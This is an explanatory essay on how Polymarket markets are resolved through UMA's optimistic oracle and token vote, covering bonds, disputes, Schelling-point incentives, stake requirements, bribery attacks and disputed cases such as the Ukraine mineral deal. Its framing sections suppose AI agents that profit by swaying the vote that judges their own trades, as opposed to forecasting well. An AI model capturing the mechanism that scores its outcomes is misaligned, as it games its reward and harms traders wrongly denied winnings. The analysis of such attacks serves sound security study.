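# Can autonomous AI agents capture the mechanisms that judge their own outcomes?

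## How does a resolution oracle decide who was right?

In a prediction market, people trade claims on future events. Someone who expects two countries to sign a treaty by a given date can buy a share that pays if they do, and someone who doubts it can take the other side. Kalshi and Polymarket are two of the larger platforms, and *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily trading volume has at times passed $1 billion. A market's resolution is the decision, made by a person or a system, about which shares were right. All the money in the market eventually goes to the traders who held those shares.

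Polymarket keeps its traders' money in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain jointly). These programs release money under fixed conditions, but they have no direct access to information about outside events, such as elections or treaties. They depend on an oracle, a mechanism that supplies this information.

### What a share pays, and why someone has to rule

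In a Yes/No market, each Yes share pays $1 if the market resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, and each No share pays the opposite way. A trader who buys 100 Yes shares at 30 cents each spends $30 and ends up with either $100 or nothing. The payoff depends on the resolution, although people often read the 30-cent price as a 30% chance that the event will happen. If the event happens but the market wrongly resolves No, the trader gets nothing and the holders of No shares are paid.

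For some questions, a data feed can supply the answer. Polymarket runs markets on whether the price of Bitcoin will go up or down over a given hour, and resolves them using two averaged prices from Chainlink, a service that supplies data to blockchains. The market resolves Up if the closing price is equal to or above the opening one, so nobody has to use any judgement.

Many questions can't be resolved with a price feed. Sui's *Resolution Patterns*, a guide for developers on another blockchain, gives the examples of whether a team won or a proposal passed. Even full information about an event can leave the answer open. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran got stuck because its rules asked for a "permanent" peace and the parties had reached an interim agreement, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.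 More data about the agreement would not have settled whether it counted, so the market needed a ruling.

Platforms differ in who decides the outcome. Kalshi resolves its own markets. Polymarket's US platform does the same, according to Polymarket Guide, with an in-house markets team that checks whether the criteria have been met. Polymarket's international platform uses UMA, a protocol that runs an "optimistic oracle", which accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it within a set time. UMA's token holders vote on disputed answers.

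### One question from rules to payout

A Polymarket question that was open in early December 2026 shows most of the steps. Traders were betting on whether any coins belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, would move before the end of the year, after years without moving.

Every market has written rules, which override its title where the two differ. The rules name a source for the answer, set an end date and are meant to cover unusual cases. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), the Satoshi market resolves to Yes only if a wallet that Arkham, a blockchain-analysis firm, labels as Satoshi's makes an outgoing or swap transaction before midnight Eastern time on 31 December. The transaction does not count if Arkham withdraws the label. If Arkham shuts down permanently, a consensus of credible sources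 replaces it.

Rules written in advance miss things, so Polymarket sometimes publishes "additional context" after trading has begun. Such a clarification is not allowed to change the basic intent of the question, and voters should take it into account. Clarifications are uncommon, but *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026), which reconstructs Polymarket's resolution records from blockchain data, counted 1,549 from question creators, most of which came before anyone had proposed an answer.

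Someone who believes the outcome is known proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750 in pUSD, Polymarket's dollar token. The proposer gets the bond back plus a reward if the answer stands, but loses the whole bond if it is wrong or too early. Polymarket's documentation says that anyone may propose, although The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reported in August 2025 that UMA was restricting the role to an approved list.

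During the two-hour challenge window that follows, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market resolves as proposed, without any voter looking at the evidence. This makes resolution quick and cheap, but it also means that a wrong proposal stands unless someone notices the error in time and is willing to risk $750 to dispute it.

A first dispute resets the process instead of sending the market to a vote. The contract that links Polymarket to UMA opens a new request, and somebody can propose an outcome again with a new bond. Nechepurenko found that on the versions of the contract that allow resets, the median times to a new proposal were between 5 and 48 minutes.

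OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of the newest version of the linking contract, explains that the first disputed request stays open and eventually reaches UMA's voters. But their answer settles only that abandoned request. The market uses the replacement request and ignores the earlier result as stale. The audit notes that this was deliberate and matches how the older contract behaved.

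Neither company's documentation explains why the process allows a second try, but the pattern of disputes suggests a reason. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied followed proposals made before the market's specified resolution time. Making a new proposal later is a better way to fix that mistake than sending the dispute to a jury.

**The second dispute.** If someone also disputes the second proposal, the question goes to UMA's Data Verification Mechanism (DVM), a vote of UMA's token holders. Before the vote, there is a debate period of 24 to 48 hours, when anyone can post evidence and arguments in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service. The Satoshi market had reached the DVM stage by 6 December, after two proposals of Yes were each disputed, and had entered what EconoTimes calls final review.

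To vote, a holder of UMA tokens must first stake them, which means locking them up as security. Votes are weighted by the number of tokens staked, so staking 100,000 UMA gives a voter a hundred times the weight of staking 1,000. Voting takes about 48 hours. In the first 24 hours, each voter commits a vote by submitting it in encrypted form, so nobody else can read it. In the second 24 hours, each voter reveals that vote, and any vote left unrevealed does not count.

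UMA's *FAQs* state that a result is valid only if at least 5 million UMA are used to vote and at least 65% of all staked UMA is voted for the same answer. A vote that misses either threshold rolls over into the next round. UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a description of the current voting system, adds that a vote becomes eligible for deletion after rolling over four times.

Besides Yes and No, voters can find that neither outcome applies, which splits the market evenly, or that the proposal came too early. UMA gives the example of a proposer who names the Eagles as Super Bowl winners five minutes before the game ends, which is wrong even if the Eagles go on to win. The Satoshi market seems to be a similar case. If no qualifying transaction had taken place by early December, a proposal of Yes was wrong, but No could not yet be right because the market had more than three weeks left to run. A finding of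 "too early" pays nobody and sends the question back for another proposal. OpenZeppelin notes that the contracts don't limit how often this can happen.

After the count, UMA takes 0.1% of the stake of every voter who chose a losing answer and every staker who failed to vote, a penalty called slashing. The tokens go to the voters on the winning side, in proportion to their stakes. As an invented example, suppose holders have staked 10 million UMA. Holders of 8 million vote Yes, holders of 1.5 million vote No, and holders of the other 0.5 million don't vote. Yes wins with 80%. Those who voted No or didn't vote lose 0.1% of their combined 2 million UMA, or 2,000 UMA, which the Yes voters share. A No voter with 10,000 UMA loses 10 of them, and a Yes voter with the same stake gains 2.5.

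UMA deliberately kept these amounts small. It pays all stakers a steady income in new tokens, and it set the penalty so that someone who always votes wrongly, or never votes, would lose roughly what they earned from staking.

Once a market resolves, trading stops and holders of winning shares exchange them for $1 each. If the result is an even split, every share is worth 50 cents. Polymarket's *Resolution*, an earlier version of its help page, explains that if voters uphold a proposal, the proposer recovers their bond and receives half of the disputer's. If voters reject it, the disputer recovers their bond and receives half of the proposer's. An undisputed market takes about two hours from proposal to resolution, and a fully disputed one takes four to six days.

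### Why should the vote be true?

No step in this procedure compares the vote with the facts. UMA's documentation describes the result as the consensus of the voters, with no single source of truth behind it. The label "incorrect" means only that a voter lost the vote. OpenZeppelin (2022), reviewing the voting system before its launch, described slashing as a transfer of stake from minority and absent voters to the majority.

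The argument that such a vote should produce the truth rests on an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. He asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station, whose only special merit as a meeting place was that each person could expect the other to think of it. Economists call an answer like this a Schelling point. In UMA's theory, the truth is the Schelling point of the vote. Voters cannot see each other's votes and gain by matching the majority, so each looks for the answer the others are likely to choose, and the most obvious one is what really happened.

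A little algebra makes the incentive plain. Take a voter with stake *s* who believes that Yes will win with probability *q* and No with probability 1 − *q*. Voting with the winners earns a small fraction *g* of the stake, and voting with the losers costs 0.001 of it. (In reality *g* depends on how many people lose, but treat it as fixed.) The expected gain from voting Yes is

*q*·*g*·*s* − (1 − *q*)·0.001·*s*,

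and the expected gain from voting No is the same expression with *q* and 1 − *q* swapped. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(2*q* − 1)·(*g* + 0.001)·*s*.

This is positive whenever *q* is above one half, so the voter should choose whichever answer they think will win. The truth affects the formula only through *q*, which reflects what voters expect of one another. If everyone came to expect a particular false answer, voting for it would pay just as well as voting honestly does when everyone expects honesty.

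Secrecy helps keep voters' expectations tied to the truth. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* explains that hiding votes until the reveal is meant to make each holder vote independently, and it states the theory's premise as "the most likely consensus of non-colluding participants is the truth." The "non-colluding" condition matters because encryption stops voters from copying votes already cast but not from agreeing on an answer beforehand. Even without any agreement, the public debate on Discord gives every voter a good idea of which way the others are leaning. This is more useful when the debate brings out evidence than when it mainly shows how confident people are.

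The algebra rests on a second premise, that voters can win or lose only through the vote itself. A voter who also holds Yes shares in the disputed market has another payoff, which may be far larger than 0.1% of a stake. This matters little for a small token holder, whose vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but it could matter a great deal for a large holder or several acting together. UMA argues that a corrupt ruling would destroy the value of the token, and it makes stakers wait seven days before they can withdraw so that they would suffer the fall. Liu and colleagues object that this loss bears no fixed relation to what someone could gain from a given market. Whether corruption is profitable therefore depends on the sums involved, and how many voters are large enough to be tempted depends on how concentrated the tokens are.

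The theory is also weakest on the questions that are hardest to answer. Schelling's argument works only when one answer stands out, as the final score of a football match does. There may be no such answer to what "permanent" means in a peace agreement, and a voter who finds the evidence evenly balanced still has to guess what the others will say. Voters can then coordinate on anything that stands out, including a past ruling or the opinion of a well-known holder.

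### How often it comes to a vote

Nechepurenko's reconstruction gives the best sense of scale. It covers 185,550 questions, on which people made 159,447 proposals and raised 1,604 disputes. The counts are a year old. They stop at block 79,721,080 of the Polygon blockchain, and the last record dates from 30 November 2025. At that cut-off, 29,430 of the questions had not yet resolved. Questions are counted as registered with the linking contract, so one real-world event can account for several.

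About 1% of proposals were disputed. Of the 1,604 disputes, 1,403 led to a reset and a new request. Just under 200, or roughly one for every 800 proposals, reached the stage where the market's outcome depends on the token holders. For those markets, the median time from second dispute to settlement was around three days, varying slightly by contract version.

The other 99% of proposals went undisputed, meaning that nobody paid to challenge them. Most are probably right, since many questions concern plain matters of record, but the 99% figure doesn't measure accuracy. Although disputes are rare, they can involve a lot of money. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports 558 disputed events in Polymarket data up to late October 2025, with a combined trading volume of about $972 million. Sports were the largest group at 31.5%, followed by politics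 and cryptocurrency.

### Capture and honest error

An adjudicator is whoever or whatever decides an outcome, in this case UMA's voters. A party with an interest in the ruling captures the adjudicator when it gains enough influence to sway the decision. It might do this by owning votes or by having leverage over the people who cast them.

Liu and colleagues write that honest errors usually come from premature proposals, technical failures and good-faith misreadings of the rules, whereas in manipulation someone sets out to bring about a false result. Capture overlaps with manipulation but isn't the same. A trader who gets a false proposal through the two-hour window has manipulated the market but hasn't captured anyone, because no adjudicator ruled. A bettor who controls a vote and uses it to support the true answer has still captured the vote, and the next ruling will be correct only if the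 bettor's interests allow it.

A wrong or unpopular ruling is weak evidence of capture. In 2025 Polymarket asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called that a suit, and others said that the pieces did not match or that he wore no tie. Wen and colleagues record that proposals of both Yes and No were disputed before the voters settled on No. Reasonable people with no money at stake could have voted either way. To show capture, one would need to know who the voters were and what they stood to gain. Blockchain records show the voters' addresses, but Nechepurenko stresses that addresses do not identify their owners.

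The issue arises for an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal) whenever such a ruling decides whether it has succeeded. An agent trying to make money on Polymarket is paid according to the resolution, so in principle it could profit by influencing the resolution instead of forecasting well. UMA's rules already allow bots to propose, dispute and vote.

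## When does corrupting the vote pay?

A UMA voter who also holds shares in a disputed market profits from corrupting the vote if a false ruling would add more to the value of the shares than helping to bring it about would cost. An oracle has economic security when no group can gain more from a false ruling than it would lose. UMA's penalties can't provide this security on their own, because they fall on the losing side, so a group big enough to win the vote pays no penalty.

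Liu and colleagues designed a voting system meant to meet the condition in every market it settles. Voters commit stake to each disputed market before they vote on it. The market pays out as soon as the votes settle the outcome, but the stake stays locked for a time, and anyone who thinks the ruling was false can appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the system leaves the payout unchanged and compensates traders with the stake that backed the false answer. Liu and colleagues tested the design in simulation, not on a live market.

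### How much stake a market needs

The model describes each disputed market with three quantities:

- *π* is an upper bound on what anyone could gain from a false ruling, in dollars.
- *α* is the share of the votes needed to decide the outcome.
- *W* is the total stake that voters have committed to the market, also in dollars.

To force a false ruling, a group must control at least *αW* of the committed stake. If the reviewer then takes that stake, the group has lost *αW* and gained at most *π*. The attack doesn't pay as long as *αW* ≥ *π*, and dividing both sides by *α* gives the requirement

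*W* ≥ *π*/*α*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false ruling could gain someone at most $600,000 and that 60% of the votes decide the outcome. The market then needs $600,000/0.6, or $1 million, of committed stake. A group that controls 60% of that stake risks $600,000 to gain $600,000, and at best breaks even. If voters had committed only $800,000, the same group would risk $480,000 for the same gain and come out ahead. The system would block that vote until voters committed more stake.

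A higher threshold lowers the required stake. At 75%, $800,000 would have been enough, although honest voters would then need more agreement to settle anything. Because the requirement is in dollars, if the token loses half its value, the same number of staked tokens protects a market half the size.

### Counting the same stake twice

Several disputed markets often go to a vote at the same time. If holders had to divide their tokens among these markets, each would have less backing, so Liu and colleagues let voters commit the same stake to more than one market, a practice called restaking.

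Suppose a second, identical market goes to a vote at the same time, and the same holders commit the same $1 million to both. Each market meets its requirement on its own. But a group with $600,000 of the stake could now decide both votes and gain up to $1.2 million, while the system can take the group's $600,000 only once.

The second condition is meant to prevent this. It divides each market's requirement among its backers in proportion to what they committed, and adds up each voter's portions across all the markets. If market *j* has requirement *r*ⱼ = *π*ⱼ/*α*ⱼ and total commitment *W*ⱼ, and a voter has committed *w*ⱼ to it, the voter's total load is the sum of *r*ⱼ·*w*ⱼ/*W*ⱼ over the markets. No voter's load may exceed their actual stake. In the example, the group supplies 60% of the backing in each market, so it carries $600,000 of each $1 million requirement. Its load is $1.2 million,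 twice its stake, so one of the markets has to wait.

Voters can still commit some of the same stake to more than one market. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two markets each require 0.6 units of stake. One voter, who has 1 unit, commits 0.6 to each market, and another voter commits 1 unit to the second market. The first voter carries the whole requirement of the first market (0.6) and 0.6/1.6 of the second market's requirement (0.225), for a total load of 0.825, which is within the limit. Restaking doesn't create extra security, though. The loads always add up to the requirements, so the markets in a batch can never require more in total than all the voters' combined stake.

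### Why the two conditions are enough

Liu and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.5) that no attack on a batch of markets is profitable if the batch meets both conditions. The proof adds up what an attack would cost the attackers.

Suppose a group has forced false rulings in one or more markets, and every voter who backed a false answer is charged in proportion to the stake they used in that market. A voter who used an amount *a* in a market with requirement *r* and total commitment *W* is charged *a*·*r*/*W*. The group must have used at least *αW* in that market to win, so the charges there add up to at least *αW*·*r*/*W* = *αr* = *π*. The charges therefore cover everything the group could have gained.

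It remains to show that nobody's bill is larger than their loss. An attacking voter loses either the total stake they used across the corrupted markets or their whole stake, whichever is smaller. By the first condition, *W* is at least *r*, so *r*/*W* is at most 1 and each charge is no larger than the stake used. By the second condition, the voter's load is no larger than their whole stake, and the bill can't exceed the load. The bill is therefore no larger than the loss. The group's gain is at most the total of its bills, which is at most the total of its losses.

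The argument depends only on the group's total gain and total loss, so it applies whether the voters hold the shares themselves or a trader outside the vote holds them and pays the voters. The conditions are somewhat stricter than necessary, since some batches that fail them would still be safe.

### Why would anyone check the evidence?

The requirement applies to stake that voters have committed, and a holder with plenty of tokens may not bother to take part. Voters have to read the rules and look for evidence, which takes about as long with $1,000 of tokens as with $1 million. UMA charges 0.1% of stake for a missed vote, however hard the question is. Someone with $1,000 staked who skips a vote loses $1 and misses out on a small share of other people's penalties, which is little reason to spend twenty minutes reading a market's rules.

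Liu and colleagues propose paying voters for taking part from a fixed pool for each market, shared in proportion to committed stake, rather than at a set rate per unit of stake. In one of their examples, a market needs 10 units of stake. Voter A has 100 units and would spend 0.9 on checking the evidence, while voter B has 1,000 units and would spend 5. B's cost per unit is lower, so a set rate attracts B first, and B commits all 1,000 units at a total cost of 5. A fixed pool of 1 attracts A but not B, so the market gets 100 units, ten times what it needs, at a cost of 1 instead of 5.

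Working out whether a given pool can attract enough voters is NP-hard even for a single market, so no known method solves every case quickly. Liu and colleagues use a shortcut that sorts voters by checking cost per unit of stake, lowest first, and adds each one whose share of the pool would cover the cost. They then search for the smallest pool that brings in enough stake this way. The resulting group is stable, meaning that no voter would gain by joining or leaving it.

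To estimate what such pools might cost, they took 3,029 Polymarket markets challenged before June 2026. They bounded the gain by each market's open interest (the value of its open positions) at the time of the challenge. They set *α* at UMA's 65% threshold and used the stakes that UMA's voters held at the time. Voting records don't show what checking costs, so they assumed averages of $0.20, $1 and $4 per voter. The lowest figure represents a quick check with AI assistance, and the other two represent roughly 5 and 20 minutes of human work at $12 an hour.

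For 99% of the markets that had enough stake available, the required pool was at most about $20 in the low-cost case, $120 in the baseline and $480 in the high-cost case. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these. The sums are small partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake needed, which also leaves the ruling to very few people.

Those figures treat each market as settled alone. When Liu and colleagues grouped the markets into the batches that UMA voted on, and used a more conservative method that guarantees both conditions, 95% of batches still needed less than $500 in the high-cost case. The most expensive 1% needed more than about $200, $1,000 and $4,000 in the three cases.

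The simulation also left out 24 markets because the combined stake of all UMA's voters fell short of the requirement. Liu and colleagues call this a security finding about UMA itself. These markets are less than 1% of the sample, but they have the most money riding on them relative to the stake behind the vote, so the condition matters most for them. No reward can fix the shortage. Liu and colleagues also found that the falling dollar value of UMA's stake after 2025 brought large markets closer to the limit.

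Even voters who turn up may not look at the evidence. Liu and colleagues assume that everyone who participates bears the cost of checking and learns the correct answer. In *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors*, Caragiannis and Schwartzbach (2023) study jurors who choose how much effort to make and don't care who wins. Such jurors can vote at random and still collect a fixed fee. Paying them according to how many others voted the same way can do better, but Caragiannis and Schwartzbach prove that any such payment rule has an equilibrium in which nobody makes any effort. If everyone else is guessing, studying the case doesn't help a juror predict their votes. They also show that for every equilibrium likely to produce the right answer, there is another equally likely to produce the wrong one.

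The same work finds that paid juries can still recover the truth with high probability when the payments are well chosen and most jurors are well informed. Voters in the system of Liu and colleagues have a further reason to check, since a reviewer may take their stake if they are wrong. But that reason weakens as appeals become less likely, and a voter who follows the discussion on Discord will usually be right without checking.

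### The older deterrent: a worthless token

No higher body reviews UMA's votes. UMA relies on the threat to its token's value to deter corrupt voting, as did Augur, an older prediction-market platform.

In its earlier documentation, UMA compared the profit from corruption with the cost of corruption. The profit is the most that an attacker could take from all the contracts that depend on the oracle, and the cost is the price of 51% of the participating tokens. If the cost stays higher than the profit, nobody has a financial reason to attack. The participating tokens must therefore be worth more than twice the profit, which is *π*/*α* again with *α* set at one half. UMA planned to raise fees when the margin narrowed and use the money to buy and destroy UMA tokens to support the price. According to UMA's *Known Issues*, token holders had to monitor the cost and profit themselves, and a foundation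 made the purchases by hand.

The price of the tokens is a real cost only if the attacker can't resell them. *Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015) describes a mechanism meant to ensure that they can't. Augur's token holders dispute an answer by staking larger and larger sums on a different one. Once a dispute bond passes 2.5% of all tokens, the token splits into one version for each possible answer. Each holder picks a version and can't switch back, and the version that attracts the most tokens within 60 days decides the market. The argument is that traders won't want to bet where voters have lied, so the false version will earn no fees and become worthless, leaving an attacker who wins the vote with tokens that nobody wants.

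The strength of this deterrent depends on how many honest holders take part. If a share *S* of all tokens moves to the true version, an attacker has to move at least as many to a false one, and loses the full value of those tokens if the false version is worthless. To deter an attack, the total value of the tokens, multiplied by *S*, must therefore exceed all the money that depends on Augur's answers. Peterson and colleagues assumed that *S* would be at least 20%. They also allowed for bets placed elsewhere that settle on Augur's answers, worth up to half the money in Augur's own markets. The total at stake is then up to 1.5 times the money in those markets, so the tokens must be worth at least 1.5/0.2 = 7.5 times that money.

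They acknowledged that the required ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. If 48% of tokens move to the true version and there are no outside bets, a ratio of about 2 is enough. If only 5% move, outside bets are twice the size of Augur's own, and the false tokens keep 5% of their value, the ratio has to be about 63. Splits are meant to be very rare, so there is little experience to show which assumptions are realistic.

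UMA's documentation doesn't describe such a split. If its token falls after a false ruling, honest voters lose the same percentage as the attackers. UMA concedes that its traditional assumption that the token would fall to zero is "probably not entirely true", because attackers could probably sell their tokens for something. The seven-day withdrawal delay is meant to limit such sales.

Liu and colleagues' objection holds however far the token falls, because the fall does not depend on the amount at stake. A scandal might take a tenth off the token's value whether the disputed market held $50,000 or $50 million. They add that none of that loss compensates the traders who were wrongly denied their winnings. The fall also depends on users recognising that the ruling was false and taking their business elsewhere. Polymarket still sends disputes to UMA after a 2025 ruling on a Ukrainian minerals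 deal that Liu and colleagues describe as a security failure.

UMA's *The Economics of Truth* (2025) defends the model by pointing out that disputes are rare and that the 2024 US presidential election market settled without one, despite having more than $3.6 billion behind it. The election market is weak evidence about the deterrent, because almost nobody could have mistaken a false ruling on the presidency for a true one, and the deterrent is needed more when a false answer looks plausible.

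### What if somebody pays the voters?

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) shows how much votes that reward agreement with the majority depend on voters acting independently. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, the blockchain on which Augur was built, credited the idea to Andrew Miller. Such a vote can be sound among independent voters and still fail when an outsider credibly promises to pay them. If voters are self-interested, as is usually assumed, each may then do better by voting falsely, whatever they expect the others to do, and the outsider may have to spend far less than the ruling is worth.

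Buterin discussed having voters post much larger deposits and making the losing side forfeit more of them when the vote is close. This would not remove the problem, but it would raise the sum that an outsider must be able to pay. He also considered plans for voters to agree on a joint response, but found that these fail because each voter gains by breaking ranks. Finally, he noted that Bitcoin's method of agreeing on transactions has a similar weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest that an attacker can't count on success. It is less clear that software built to maximise profit would be as honest.

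UMA replies that its rules are not fixed. If someone offered bribes, token holders could vote to raise the reward for honest voting, and would want to because a successful bribe would ruin the value of their tokens. An attacker who foresaw this would not try. The reply works only if holders find out about the offer and act before the vote ends. It also depends on the token-value deterrent, so any doubts about that deterrent apply here too.

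*Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, offers another reply. One trader's gain is usually another's loss, so the traders who would lose from a false ruling have reason to make a counter-offer, and an outsider who starts a bidding war and loses it can face a very large bill. Some voters will also stay honest or never hear of the offers. All this makes bribery riskier, but it doesn't make the ruling more truthful, since the side with more money has the advantage, as the post acknowledges. The losing side may also be thousands of small traders with no easy way to act together. A commenter on the post adds that a right of appeal helps, because a briber might have to pay again in each round.

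In a follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) explained why a voting system can't solve the problem using only the recorded votes. Suppose 80% of voters choose B and 20% choose A. Perhaps B is true and 20% of the voters took a bribe, or perhaps A is true and 80% did. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, and the system has no other information to distinguish them.

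His solution was to bring in outside judgement. Anyone who believed a result was false could put down a large deposit, the system would split in two, and users would decide which version to trust. Augur takes a similar approach. He wanted to keep splits for emergencies because users can't study every question. He also worried that machines, including autonomous agents, could not tell which version was honest, and suggested that they follow the one whose token had the higher market price. He was describing programs that could only follow fixed instructions, but AI agents can now read the news.

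The reviewer in Liu and colleagues' system also judges from outside the vote. Voters who accept a bribe can still lose their stake, so a briber would have to compensate them for that loss as well. If the stake requirement holds, the false ruling isn't worth enough to cover that loss.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof is mathematically valid, but it assumes that every disputed market has one correct answer, that *π* is an upper bound on the gain, and that the reviewer always catches and punishes a false ruling.

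Liu and colleagues' model assumes that a dispute has a correct answer. Many disputes do, including those over premature proposals, which were behind more than half of the challenges in their study. The model leaves out ambiguous markets, because it makes no sense to punish a false vote if nobody can say which vote was false. This excludes the dispute over Zelensky's suit and probably the one over a "permanent" peace with Iran.

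Peterson and colleagues give an older example. In 2006 the betting site TradeSports took bets on whether North Korea would fire a missile that landed outside its airspace by the end of July. North Korea did, and the launch was widely reported, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it, so TradeSports ruled that the conditions had not been met. They write that honest token holders on Augur might have split over such a case, with both versions of the token keeping some value. The penalty for choosing the "false" version would then shrink or disappear.

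Open interest is a cautious estimate of what an attacker could make on the market itself, since collecting all of it would require owning every winning share. It doesn't cover outside bets that settle on the oracle's answer. Peterson and colleagues call these bets "parasitic" and concede that nobody can know their total, so nobody can be certain that the oracle is secure. UMA lists the same problem among its known issues. Open interest can also jump during a dispute. Augur could adjust its fees only once a week, and Peterson and colleagues warned that a popular sporting event might push up open interest before the fees could adjust. A system that fixes the required stake at the time of the challenge would have a similar weakness if traders kept buying afterwards.

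**An honest reviewer.** Liu and colleagues assume that someone appeals every manipulated ruling in time and that the reviewer then punishes the right voters. They don't say who the reviewer should be, and they leave the length of the appeal window to later work. A short window might close before anyone has put together a case, while a long one ties up stake needed in other markets. A larger problem is that the whole calculation depends on the reviewer's decision. If attackers expect the reviewer to side with them or not to act, they no longer expect to lose *αW*, however much stake the voters have committed.

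## Which contested Polymarket rulings look like manipulation?

Most disputes on Polymarket correct ordinary mistakes. Premature proposals caused more than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied. Few proposals are disputed, and Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the share at about 1.5%, slightly above the rate that Nechepurenko found.

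By early June, Polymarket had logged more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). The increase could mean that each market is more likely to be disputed, or only that Polymarket runs more markets.

The best-known rulings aren't a fair sample, because reporters write about the cases in which people lost a lot of money and were angry. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a report from March 2025, lists earlier disputes over whether Barron Trump had been involved in a presidential meme coin, whether searchers had "found" the OceanGate submersible, and who had won Venezuela's contested election. Critics called those decisions subjective, whereas in the case that prompted the report, people alleged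 rigging.

### A mineral deal that nobody had signed

In early 2025 the United States and Ukraine were negotiating over American access to Ukrainian minerals. Polymarket ran a market called "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?", in which people traded about $7 million. Coinlive's *Polymarket Under Scrutiny for $7M Trump-Ukraine Deal Bet* reports that the market's rules required official confirmation from both governments.

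Someone proposed Yes before any such agreement existed. Someone else disputed the proposal, so the question went to UMA's token holders, who chose Yes. The market still had about a week to run, and the correct ruling was "too early". Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a settlement failure because public evidence showed that the market was not ready to resolve.

Between 24 and 25 March the price of Yes rose from 9% to 100%. The starting price shows that traders with money at stake thought a Yes ruling unlikely shortly before it happened. That is better evidence of manipulation than the last part of the rise, which only reflects the ruling.

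Suspicion fell on a "whale", a holder with enough tokens to affect a vote. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, repeated a report that one whale had used three accounts to cast 5 million UMA, about 25% of the votes. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* instead named one wallet, BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA and was among the five largest stakers. The wallet may have been one of the three accounts, but the report doesn't connect them.

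The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025) reported that Polymarket called the alleged attack "unprecedented". The company told users on Discord that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification", but refused to give refunds, saying this was not a "market failure". *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reported that Polymarket conceded the market had resolved too soon but stood by UMA's voting process. These positions are consistent only if a ruling is valid whenever the voters follow the procedure, even if they get the answer wrong.

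UMA's supporters denied that a governance attack had occurred and said that the oracle had worked. Another explanation is that both companies were careless. An X user quoted in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* said that Polymarket had issued its clarification at the last minute, after all the votes had been committed. This is one person's claim on social media, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, people who voted Yes could not have taken the clarification into account, and the vote may have gone wrong without anyone planning it.

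The sums aren't clear evidence of an attack either. The largest winner made just over $55,000 and the largest loser lost about $73,000. The owner of BornTooLate.eth had started buying UMA more than a year earlier, and the holding was worth many times the largest win, so it seems unlikely that it was built up for this market. But someone who already had the tokens could have used them opportunistically, and would have kept them after voting with the winning side. One person could also have spread bets over several accounts. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* doesn't trace any bet to the wallet's owner.

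### What can a quarter of the votes explain?

Later accounts made the whale sound more powerful than its reported share of the votes allows. In May 2026, The Block's *Polymarket probes suspected private key compromise of internal top-up wallet on Polygon* said that a single actor with roughly 25% of UMA's voting power had "allegedly forced" the Yes ruling. A 25% share can't force a ruling alone, because UMA requires 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer.

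If 5 million tokens were 25% of the vote, about 20 million tokens took part. Yes needed at least 13 million of them, so at least 8 million of the roughly 15 million tokens voted from outside the reported bloc must also have gone to Yes. That is more than half, so the bloc's votes alone don't explain the ruling.

The bloc may still have decided the result. If the whale had voted for another answer, Yes would have needed about 87% of everyone else's votes to pass. These reports don't show whether Yes had that much support. If it had fallen short, the question would have rolled over to another round, giving voters time to read Polymarket's clarification.

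The many others who voted Yes may have misread the rules or the news, or they may have been following the whale. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralised prediction markets, suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer early, and it refers to the minerals market. But UMA encrypts votes until the reveal, so voters could not see how the whale had voted with the 5 million tokens. They would have had to guess from the discussion on Discord or from what they knew of the whale.

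The other Yes votes may have come from a few people. *SoK* found that thirteen wallets together held more than the 65% needed to pass a vote. One person can control several wallets, so the real bloc could have been larger than 25%, but this is speculation without evidence about who owned them.

### Zelensky's suit

The other three disputes were about what a rule meant. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* records that the market on Zelensky's clothing was to resolve Yes if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Under the rules, the answer would come from a consensus of credible reporting. People could therefore dispute both whether the outfit he wore to the NATO summit on 24 June was a suit and whether the press had called it one.

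People arguing for Yes relied on press coverage. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* found that most outlets covering the summit had said Zelenskyy wore a suit. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, argued that the rules required voters to judge what the media believed, rather than give their own opinion of the clothes. He considered the evidence of the media's view overwhelming.

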